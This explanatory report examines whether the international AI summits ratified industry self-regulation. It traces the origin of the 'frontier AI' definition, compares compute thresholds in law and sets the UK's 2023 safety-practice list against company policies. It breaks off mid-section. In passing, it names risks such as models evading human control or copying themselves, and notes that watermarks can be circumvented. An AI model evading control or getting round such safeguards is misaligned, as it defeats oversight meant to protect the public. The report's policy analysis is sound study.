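# Did the AI summits ratify industry self-regulation instead of imposing rules?

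## What were the AI summits, and what does it mean to say industry captured them?

The AI summits are a series of international meetings at which governments and technology companies discuss the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence and what to do about them. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, the last of these in February 2026. Every summit ended with a declaration by governments, and at three of the four, the leading AI companies signed a text as well.

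Critics have said since the first summit that industry captured the process, but they do not all mean the same thing. Some make the self-regulation claim, that governments endorsed the companies' own safety practices and so spared them binding rules. Others make the entry-barrier claim, that large companies used safety concerns to obtain rules that keep rivals out. Readers can check both claims by looking at what the summit texts contain, where that content came from and what followed from it.

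### The four summits

| Summit | Host | Main government text | Main company text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | Statement on safety testing, joint with governments |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | No close equivalent; a coalition on AI's environmental footprint |
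| New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments |

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union joined the first declaration, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). On the second day, leaders from ten countries and the EU met with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. That meeting produced a chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), in which governments and companies recognised the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models.

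At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement a day later. Both appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Sixteen companies also made voluntary safety commitments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), and others joined after the summit. These commitments concern "frontier AI", roughly the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and their text was more detailed than anything from Bletchley.

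The Paris summit broke the pattern. Fifty-eight countries signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The companies' most visible joint act was to join a coalition on sustainable AI, which deals with the environment rather than dangerous capabilities. *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025), from France's ecology ministry, lists 37 technology firms among the coalition's 91 partners.

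The New Delhi Declaration had the most endorsers of any summit declaration. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, counted 88 countries and international organisations at its adoption, including the United States and China. The later list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund. At the summit, companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected.

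A summit declaration is a political statement, not a law. In it, governments record what they agree on and what they intend. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and a statute binds companies because a regulator or a court can act on a breach. A government that ignores a declaration may be embarrassed but will not be taken to court for it. In the Bletchley declaration, governments "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be transparent. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records EU member states' approval of the Paris text as an "NBI", Council shorthand for a non-binding instrument. The company texts are voluntary commitments, public promises that no law requires and no authority can enforce as such.

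### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when public policy is steered towards the interests of the industry it should govern, in ways that harm the public. In the classic account, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they cannot do alone, above all control who enters their market. A licensing requirement, for example, can keep out new competitors and so protect existing firms' prices.

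Wei, Ezell and colleagues point out in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) that most people who talk about capture in AI policy still have this model in mind. Their own definition is wider. It requires both a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers that brought the outcome about, so neither a bad policy that companies had no hand in nor a good policy they successfully lobbied for counts as capture. The definition covers weak rules and missing rules as well as rules that shut out competitors.

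It also covers less visible forms of influence than lobbying or donations. Companies can shape the information officials rely on, for instance by deciding what to disclose about a model. They can benefit from officials' respect for people who build the technology. They can also influence officials indirectly, by funding academic research or cultivating the press.

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 to find out which of these channels mattered in the United States. Agenda-setting, which means influence over which problems and remedies officials discuss, came up in 15 of them. Advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in nine. Intellectual or social status came up in seven, as did influence through the media. Only four interviewees thought donations and gifts were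 important at the time.

Interviewees gave one example of agenda-setting that bears directly on the summits: companies' published self-governance practices, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the voluntary commitments AI companies made at the White House in 2023. An executive at a US think tank thought such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer described another method, saying that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where officials are about as likely to win as a civilian who disputes the military's own statistics with the military.

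A summit has no statute to amend, so this is the kind of influence to look for. But the study can only suggest where to look. It covered US policy rather than the summits, and the interviews took place before Seoul. Four of the 17 interviews were with people from EU or UK organisations, and none were with current staff of companies that develop general-purpose models. The interviewer also showed participants a list of channels and asked which were relevant, so the counts partly reflect the list. Each count is the number of interviews in which a channel came up, which is weak evidence of how much influence the channel had.

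The experts did not agree on what the public interest was. They proposed 14 different goals for AI regulation, and harm prevention was the only one that nearly all of them shared. Most did not believe that industry had captured US AI policy at that point, though many disliked how much influence it had.

### Self-regulation, co-regulation and binding rules

"Self-regulation" is almost as loose a word as "capture". Four questions help to pin it down.

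| | Self-regulation | Co-regulation | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The company or an industry body | Industry, within limits that a public authority sets | A legislature or regulator |
| Who judges compliance? | The company | The authority, or an auditor it recognises | A regulator and the courts |
| What does a breach cost? | Reputation | Loss of approval, then legal penalties | Fines, orders or exclusion from the market |
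| Who may change the text? | The company, when it likes | Industry, with the authority's consent | The legislature or regulator |

Real arrangements give mixed answers. If a government writes a list of good practices but leaves every company free to ignore it, the first answer looks like regulation and the other three do not. Conversely, a parliament may copy a company's internal policy into a statute, which makes it a binding rule whatever its origin.

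Self-regulation is also not the same thing as capture. Wei and colleagues note that it can often be beneficial, and a voluntary promise may be a step towards law. On this view, the problem starts when the promise replaces the law. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, took roughly this position. She was one of the few civil society representatives present on the second day at Bletchley. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak* (2023), she welcomed the momentum towards independent testing but called the companies' agreement "fragile" until lawmakers put it into national regulation.

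### Two claims that need different evidence

If the self-regulation claim is right, the summit texts should contain few or no duties. They should defer to company practice, leave the important judgements to the companies and attach no penalty to a breach. If the entry-barrier claim is right, the texts should contain, or at least lead to, duties that large firms can afford and small ones cannot, such as licences or mandatory tests. Because a text without duties keeps no firm out of the market, evidence for one claim will usually count against the other, at least where both concern the same document.

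The critics at Bletchley did not always separate the claim about self-regulation from the claim about entry barriers. In the Guardian article *Rishi Sunak's AI plan has no teeth*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against concentrated corporate power, and Georg Riekeles dismissed the declaration as vague and the testing agreement as "entirely voluntary". They complained that the declaration and the agreement gave powerful corporations a privileged seat in the debate on regulation. They also attacked the idea that society is safe only if big technology companies keep exclusive control of AI models, which is the usual justification for entry barriers.

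Kak makes both claims together in the AI Now Institute's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited but Meaningful Progress*. She describes a "complete industry capture of this conversation", then warns that if industry sets the tone, the resulting regulation will further entrench its interests.

Other critics focused more on the agenda and the process. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* reported that 11 organisations at the summit had signed a letter opposing the summit's focus on future dangers, which they thought crowded out present harms such as discrimination and lost jobs. In the same article, Marietje Schaake of Stanford University said policymaking should be independent and not an opening for corporate capture. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, found it suspicious that so many companies were so willing to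 sign up to a risk-based approach.

The entry-barrier claim came mainly from defenders of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt. They feared that safety rules would suit firms that keep their models closed. Much of this argument was about President Biden's executive order on AI that week, rather than the summit. Some academics thought the order would favour large private developers. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* disputed the claim during the summit, on the grounds that not every safety rule amounts to capture and that challengers to the big firms were also asking governments to step in.

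Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture serve their own interests. Their examples include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which releases models openly. Such accusations may still be right, but they are weak evidence on their own.

Most of the experts worried about weak rules or no rules at all, and only three of the 17 interviews touched on competition. One expert said that AI companies were not yet trying to build regulatory moats because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, a reason that could apply only for a while. An economist doubted that legal barriers matter much when a single training run costs a billion dollars, since the price already keeps newcomers out. That argument is fair for firms that train the largest models from scratch, but less persuasive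 for those who adapt an existing open model at a fraction of the cost, the group open-source advocates had in mind.

The former congressional staffer explained how one company could want both weak rules and high barriers. A large company may want the law to copy what it already does. Such a law would burden the company no more than self-regulation, but it would be a barrier to newcomers, who would have to spend money to reach the company's level. A company can also want a voluntary standard first and a law that copies it later. So a voluntary text does not rule out the entry-barrier claim for good. The claim then has to be judged by whatever law comes next, and by whether that law requires more than the leading firms were already doing.

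### Six tests

Six questions, put to each summit text, should bring out which claim fits it, if either does.

1. Origin of content: did the practices in the text already exist inside the companies, or did officials, academics or campaigners bring them in?
2. Authorship: who wrote the words? The publisher may not be the author. The UK government put the Seoul commitments on its website, but AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents that still awaited a second editor's check, lists them as the proposal of a private-sector company.
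3. Obligation: must anyone do anything, or do the signatories only encourage, note and recognise?
4. Discretion: how much may a company decide for itself, such as the level of risk at which it will stop?
5. Sanction: what happens after a breach, and who makes it happen?
6. Effect on entry: would compliance cost a newcomer more than an incumbent, or keep the newcomer off the market altogether?

Weak obligations, wide discretion and no sanctions fit the self-regulation claim, while firm duties with a high cost of entry fit the other. But these features only describe a text, and capture is a claim about causes. The first two tests matter so much because a weak text doesn't show capture without some sign that companies influenced its content or drafting.

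A summit can end without rules for at least two reasons other than industry capture. The host may not want them. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who convened the Bletchley summit, said on 26 October 2023 that his government would not "rush to regulate". ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* contrasted this with calls from firms across the sector for more clarity and oversight, so on that account the government preferred the hands-off approach and business in general did not. The few companies at the frontier may have wanted something different from the rest. At New Delhi, Nolan reported, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised oversight of AI and urged other countries to build on American technology. That policy also suits the commercial interest of American firms, and we can't tell from the policy alone which came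 first.

Diplomacy is the other explanation. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) described a trade-off that any such scheme faces between winning the parties' support and being able to enforce the rules, and considered Bletchley unlikely to produce a definitive international regime. Governments with very different legal systems had to agree on every sentence, and the Bletchley text expressly allowed policies to differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". In Paris, two of the most important AI powers did not sign the statement, even though it was not binding. A draft that imposed real duties would presumably have lost more signatures, whatever the companies wanted.

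Neither explanation rules out industry influence. Companies may have set the agenda by helping to shape the preferences that ministers brought to the summits. But showing this requires specific evidence, such as a company's policy reappearing in a government's text, or a government dropping duties it had wanted after hearing from the firms.

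## Where did the term "frontier AI" come from, and whom did it cover?

On 16 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, the UK government announced that it would seek a global consensus on the risks of "frontier AI". Jack Stilgoe, an academic and advocate of responsible AI, replied online that ministers had let the industry set the agenda and that OpenAI had coined the term. If he was right, the summit used a company's term to define which AI systems it covered.

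Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked Stilgoe for his source. The first proper definition Ó hÉigeartaigh could find was in a July 2023 paper, which had a few OpenAI co-authors "but predominantly others", and he understood that people had used the term earlier. The exchange prompted Brigitte Nerlich, who writes about the language of science, to look for those earlier uses. She described her findings in a blog post, Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023).

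### Did OpenAI coin it?

Nerlich found the phrase in news reports from about 2018, several of them Chinese. In March 2018 China Daily reported that China's science minister, Wan Gang, had promised to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". A month later CIO Magazine described China as the leader in frontier AI research such as deep learning. The earliest journal article she found is a 2019 paper on medicine by Chinese authors.

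So OpenAI did not invent the phrase. But the writers in these examples used "frontier" as an ordinary adjective for cutting-edge work, not as a label for a class of models that needed special rules. The second meaning dates from July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed how governments might regulate the most capable models.

Ó hÉigeartaigh was right about the authors, though a headcount understates OpenAI's role. Of the 24 authors, four listed OpenAI as an affiliation and a fifth had worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. Three more came from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper credits three people with a significant contribution that included writing, research and setting its direction, and two of them worked at OpenAI. The third, Markus Anderljung, was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. OpenAI also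 published the paper on its website. A more accurate version of Stilgoe's charge would be that OpenAI staff helped write the first definition of frontier AI as a category for regulation.

### How danger dropped out of the definition

Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The group's examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. The definition covered models that might be dangerous because the group wanted safety practices to start before anyone knew whether a model was. The group thought no deployed model had such capabilities yet, but that regulators should assume the next generation might.

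The definition's obvious drawback, which its authors admitted, is that somebody has to judge how dangerous a model is likely to be before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. Some of them preferred to define frontier development as work that pushes the limits of AI capability, for example by using more computing power than any model already on the market.

Companies soon adopted a definition of that kind. On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body open only to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) defined these as large-scale models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", without requiring that they be dangerous.

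The voluntary commitments that seven companies made at the White House that month also used a relative test. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine interpreted this as excluding every model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 (*White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that future models no better than GPT-4 would also be excluded.

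The British government changed its definition of frontier AI in the autumn. In April it had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. As Making Science Public records, the September announcement still defined frontier AI by dangerous capabilities, in almost the same words as a July blog post by three of the paper's authors. By the end of October, the definition no longer mentioned danger. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of safety practices for companies, defines frontier AI as very capable general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed" the best models of the day.

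The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for people following the event, describes its definition as building on those of "various civil society and corporate actors". This definition and the Forum's both contain the phrase "can perform a wide variety of tasks", and both compare a model with the capabilities "present in" the most advanced ones. The shared wording is good evidence that the government drew on the Forum's definition, although it doesn't show whether a company suggested the wording or an official took it from a website. The main British change was to add "match or", which brought in models that only equalled the best.

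The Seoul commitments, in the copy kept by AGORA, repeat the British wording with small changes.

| Text | What makes a model "frontier" | Is danger part of the test? | Narrow models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | High capability, and possible capabilities that pose severe risks to public safety | Yes | Out |
| Frontier Model Forum, founding rule, July 2023 | Exceeds the most advanced existing models | No | Out |
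| Emerging Processes, October 2023 | Matches or exceeds today's most advanced models | No | Out |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Matches or exceeds today's most advanced models | Only for narrow models | Some in |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models | No | Out |

Emerging Processes still has a separate definition of dangerous capabilities, and the Seoul commitments concern severe risks. But danger no longer determined which models counted as frontier. Companies were instead to look for it in their frontier models.

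Whether a model counted as frontier AI depended on how it compared with the best models of the day, but neither Emerging Processes nor the Seoul commitments explains how to make that comparison. They contain no benchmark, computing threshold or list of models, and they name nobody to settle doubtful cases. The government knew about this gap, since its introduction to the summit mentions work to identify where the frontier was. The Seoul commitments still left each company to decide which of its own models qualified.

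### Who was in and who was out

A market leader's newest general-purpose model clearly falls inside the summit wording. The UK government's discussion paper for Bletchley, *Frontier AI*, gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. According to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the six companies that published safety policies for the summit were Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Even a leader's model leaves the category once clearly better models arrive, because it no longer matches the most advanced ones, though millions of people may still be using it.

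Read literally, the summit wording excludes a general-purpose model that performs about as well as the leaders did a year ago, because it neither matches nor exceeds the current best. Yet that model may have the same capabilities that made last year's leaders worrying. The definition in Anderljung and colleagues would still cover it for as long as those capabilities posed a severe risk, no matter how far the leaders had advanced. They also gave examples of how quickly others can catch up. DeepMind had a model better than OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it, and users posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online within a week. In *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), UK government officials also wrote that open-source models would almost certainly improve behind the frontier.

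The Frontier Model Forum has since loosened its definition and now counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. A model would normally qualify, then, only if it were less than a year behind the leaders. The Forum says it deliberately made the definition wider than the current state of the art so that more developers can take part. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the definition gives developers who trail the leaders a cutoff date to measure their models against.

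The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) called the 16 companies that signed at Seoul "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". They ranged from OpenAI and Google to IBM, Samsung and Naver. But significance is not the test in the text they signed, and a signatory whose best model trailed the leaders could argue that most of its promises did not yet apply to anything it made.

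A narrow biology model, such as one built to predict how to make a pathogen more virulent, falls outside both Emerging Processes and the Seoul commitments, however dangerous it is, because it is not general-purpose. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left such models out because they thought the harm was foreseeable and better handled by more targeted law. They cited a drug-discovery system that researchers had set to look for toxic molecules. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

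The Bletchley Declaration is the exception, because the UK government and the other signatories extended the term to "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". This wording arguably covers the biology model, but the full sentence also seems to require the model to match today's most advanced models, and it is hard to know what that means for a system with only one task. The companies' promises at Seoul did not include the extension.

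### What lawmakers used instead

Legislators who later wrote binding rules needed a test that a company could apply before training a model and a regulator could check afterwards. Most chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Law | Main test | Who faces the strictest rules |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers of any model in the category |
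| California SB 53 | Foundation model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers with revenue of at least $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California since March 2026 | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California |

The American figures come from Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. New York's act originally covered only models whose training compute cost at least $100 million and smaller models derived from larger ones, but the legislature replaced both provisions with California's language.

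The European test is the closest to the summit wording, since the act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But it adds a numerical threshold and a body that decides which models are covered, both of which the summit texts lack. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to be covered, and must show that the model is less capable than the leading ones to be exempted. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative, after weighing factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology changes.

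These tests differ on the model that is a year behind. California covers it if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its rank, though a developer with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from the strictest rules. In the EU, the developer could argue that the model should not be covered. The narrow biology model still falls outside both categories, because the European one is limited to general-purpose models and the Californian one to foundation models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which his successor revoked, did address models trained mainly on biological sequence data, setting their reporting threshold at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general figure.

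A fixed compute threshold identifies frontier models less accurately over time. Maldonado notes that no model on the market had crossed 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden's order introduced the figure. Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of these will no longer be near the frontier, while more efficient training methods let some very capable models stay below the threshold. Maldonado proposes a definition based on capabilities, which a federal centre would keep up to date in consultation with the private sector. The frontier would still move, as in the summits' definition, but a public body would decide where it lies.

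### A burden on the largest developers, or a distraction?

On one reading, the term rightly put the burden on the companies doing the riskiest work. The UK government wrote Emerging Processes for "a very small number of AI organisations" and did not expect companies working at lower levels of risk to consider the same range of measures. The Bletchley signatories gave developers of frontier systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. Such a definition does little to keep rivals out, since a newcomer falls under it only after catching up with the leaders.

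In the paper behind the category, Anderljung and colleagues also asked for much more than the summits delivered. They thought self-regulation was unlikely to provide enough protection and wanted governments to enforce safety standards, with licensing among the options. They listed regulatory capture among the dangers of their own proposal. If OpenAI's staff helped to shape the agenda through this paper, they did so by proposing regulation, at least in writing.

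Critics saw the term as a distraction from present harms, a complaint 11 organisations made in their letter at Bletchley. Stilgoe called the risks under discussion "mostly imaginary". Noel Sharkey, a roboticist quoted by Making Science Public, pointed to systems already used in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance that had proved inaccurate and prejudiced against people of colour.

The UK government's own account of the summit's scope partly supports the critics. The government chose to concentrate on misuse and loss of control, and left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other international bodies and to each country's domestic policy. It denied that this was meant to minimise them, and the Bletchley Declaration does call fairness, privacy and bias "critically important". To show that the summit also slowed work on those problems, critics would need an example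 of a rule on hiring software or police surveillance that stalled because officials were busy with frontier AI, and neither Stilgoe nor Sharkey gave one.

The distraction reading is right about the agenda, but its claims about effects are unproven. The burden reading correctly identifies who was addressed but overstates the burden, because the companies could decide for themselves which models to count. The two readings are compatible, because a definition that singles out the largest developers' best models also leaves out everything else those developers sell. If one of the 16 Seoul signatories built a hiring tool on an older model, the company's specific promises about risk thresholds would not apply to that tool.

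## Did the UK's 2023 list of safety practices only repeat what companies already did?

On 27 October 2023, five days before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published Emerging Processes, a list of 42 practices that companies could adopt to make frontier AI safer. Much of the outline came from company promises, but the details often went beyond what the companies had promised, and no company's published policy covered the whole list. If the list had only recorded what companies were already doing, it would support the self-regulation claim, because the government would have endorsed the industry's existing practices.

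### Two publications on one day

The government's list is easy to confuse with a page it published the same day under almost the same title, which linked to leading AI companies' safety policies. The companies wrote those policies themselves, after the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked for them in September. Donelan distinguished between the two when she reported to the House of Commons on 9 November. In the record on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), she takes credit for the companies' policies "along with a catalogue of the possible policies".

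The press release named six companies, but the UK government's page of company answers includes a seventh, Inflection, which was building a personal AI assistant. The same seven had made voluntary commitments at the White House in July, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).

The nine areas of safety that the government had asked the companies about became the headings of Emerging Processes. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* describes the areas as "outlined by the UK Government" and says the company gave its answers in a letter dated 5 October. So officials had settled the headings at least three weeks before the list came out, and did not take them from the companies' answers. They could still have borrowed details from Anthropic's letter while they finished the list.

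### Where the nine areas came from

In *Emerging Processes*, the UK government notes that many leading companies had committed to six of the nine areas in July 2023. It doesn't mention the White House there, but the six areas closely match the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

| Area in Emerging Processes | Practices | Nearest earlier source | What the UK government added or changed |
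|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | 7 | ARC Evals and Anthropic, September 2023 | Notice to governments; a wider range of risks |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | 4 | White House commitment 1 | Tests during training; deeper access for outsiders |
| Model reporting and information sharing | 3 | White House commitments 2 and 6 | Reports to government before and during training |
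| Security controls | 8 | White House commitment 3 | Supply chains, incident plans, staff screening |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | 3 | White House commitment 4 | Rules on whom to tell about a weakness |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | 3 | White House commitment 5 | Text as well as sound and images, but softer wording |
| Research on risks | 4 | White House commitment 7 | Defensive tools, ready by the time of release |
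| Preventing and monitoring misuse | 6 | None in July; partly existing company practice | Plans for withdrawing a model quickly |
| Data input controls and audits | 4 | None in July | Outside scrutiny of training data |

The British list has no counterpart to the eighth White House commitment, which was to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Twenty-five of the 42 practices fall within the six areas of the companies' July commitments, so the charge of repetition is fair for the headings but less fair for the practices under them. In July, for example, the companies promised red teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, for all major public releases of new models within the commitments' scope, with some outside experts involved. The British list adds tests during training and after release. It also includes giving outside evaluators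 enough time, a copy of the model without its safeguards, and the means to train that copy further. This access lets evaluators find out what a thief could do with the model after removing its safeguards, which they cannot learn from the finished product alone.

In July, companies promised to publish a report on each significant new model when it came out. Under the British list, a company would tell the government before training starts how much computing power it plans to use and explain why the training run does not pose an unacceptable risk. It would report again during training, and would tell the authorities about accidents and near misses. Getting this information early would give officials at least some chance to object before the model exists.

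The government asked for less on labelling AI-generated content than the companies had already promised. In July the companies agreed to develop robust watermarks or other marks of origin for sound and images, plus tools to check whether content came from their systems. Emerging Processes only invites them to research such techniques and "explore" watermarks and databases of AI output. The government's reason was that users with moderate skill could get round some watermarks, and nobody could guarantee that any method would work at scale.

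The government presented misuse and training data as its own additions to the July areas, but the measures against misuse were not all new to the companies. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) had already described rules on acceptable use, training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and software that flags harmful prompts and answers. Emerging Processes recommends all three kinds of measure. One of its examples, in which a written list of principles guides a model's training, is recognisably Anthropic's Constitutional AI method. The practices on training data have no such obvious precedent in Anthropic's policy.

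### Who invented responsible capability scaling?

Under responsible capability scaling, a company decides in advance which safeguards each dangerous ability would require, and stops developing or releasing a model if those safeguards are not ready. Donelan called it a kind of smoke alarm for AI developers. It is the first area in Emerging Processes and the one most often traced to a single company.

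Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A chess program belongs at level 1. Anthropic put Claude 2 at level 2, which is for models that show early signs of dangerous knowledge but are too unreliable to be of practical use to an attacker. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show an early ability to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

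Each level has two sets of safeguards, one for keeping the model secure and one for releasing it. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet them. It has since revised that promise, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The company left level 4 undefined in 2023 but promised to define it before training any level 3 model.

In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired the policy. ARC Evals tested models for dangerous capabilities and was then part of the non-profit Alignment Research Center. It became an independent organisation, METR, in December 2023.

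A week after Anthropic published, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the evaluator's own version, crediting the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content. METR lists five parts of a good policy: limits on dangerous capabilities, protections, tests that give early warning, a response if protections fall behind, and accountability. The government's seven practices include all five, along with fitting safeguards to each stage of a model's use, from internal trials to irreversible release, and sharing risk assessments with governments and other AI companies. The government's wording on stopping is also closer to METR's than to Anthropic's, because both ask whether a company is prepared to pause, while Anthropic made an outright commitment.

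Influence also ran from governments to Anthropic, which wrote that its policy reflected "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US, as well as the work of ARC Evals. METR wrote that it had been consulting several parties, and its footnote to that statement cited a speech by Donelan, a press release from a California state senator and Anthropic's announcement. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that METR was advising Anthropic and the British government at about the same time. The government's list of contributors to Emerging Processes includes the Alignment Research Center. On this evidence, officials and Anthropic drew on a common source, and officials could also consult Anthropic's policy.

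In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the government on this area, Anthropic said it was "heartened" by British support for the idea and hoped that all frontier developers would adopt such policies. As the former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues, a company gains when officials recommend its existing practices to its rivals. But the gain is small if the rivals are free to ignore the recommendation.

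The government also asked for more than Anthropic was offering. In *Responsible Scaling* (2024), Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy compared Anthropic's policy with the British text on this one area. They counted 27 detailed recommendations in the British text and picked out a handful they judged essential for any such policy to do much to reduce catastrophic risk. Anthropic did well on several of these, including the commitment to pause. But it had not promised to tell governments when a model crossed a threshold, except in an emergency in which a malicious developer was advancing dangerously fast. Under the British text, companies should notify the authorities when a model reaches the threshold and again before they release it. Anthropic also left outside checks of its test results until level 4, which the researchers considered too late.

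Anderson-Samways and colleagues' other main complaint was that Anthropic's policy tolerated too much risk. Anthropic had tentatively proposed that a model would reach level 4 when misuse of AI in some field, such as biological weapons, became as great a risk as misuse without AI. The researchers cited an estimate of about one biological catastrophe per hundred years without AI. According to a survey they used, the highest risk that regulators in other industries tolerate for accidents killing at least 1,000 people ranges from one in 10,000 to one in ten billion a year. Anthropic's threshold therefore looks very lax. But the comparison with other industries was the researchers' own, and the British government asked only for thresholds specific enough that different observers would agree on whether a model had crossed them. The findings on notification and outside checks are better evidence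 that the list went beyond Anthropic's policy, because those requests are in the British text itself.

### Who advised on the list?

Emerging Processes has no named authors. In the acknowledgements, the UK government thanks nine organisations, none of them AI companies, and four Oxford academics for commenting on drafts, discussing research questions and suggesting practices. The organisations include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Future of Life Institute and the RAND Corporation. According to a separate line, officials showed the document to the companies before publication. It is unclear from that line whether the companies asked for changes or got any.

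Industry ideas could also have reached the list through the experts. The Centre for the Governance of AI employed Markus Anderljung, who had written the July paper on frontier regulation with OpenAI staff, and Emerging Processes cites that paper. The Alignment Research Center's evaluators had helped Anthropic with its policy. These links show that a small group of specialists worked with both the government and the companies, a kind of influence Wei and colleagues found hard to measure. They don't show that a company dictated anything, and the companies may not have welcomed some of what the specialists contributed.

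The UK government's press release quoted Adam Leon Smith of BCS, the professional body for computing, as saying the document "sets a new bar for research and development". His endorsement deserves less weight because BCS was among the document's contributors.

### What the companies' answers left out

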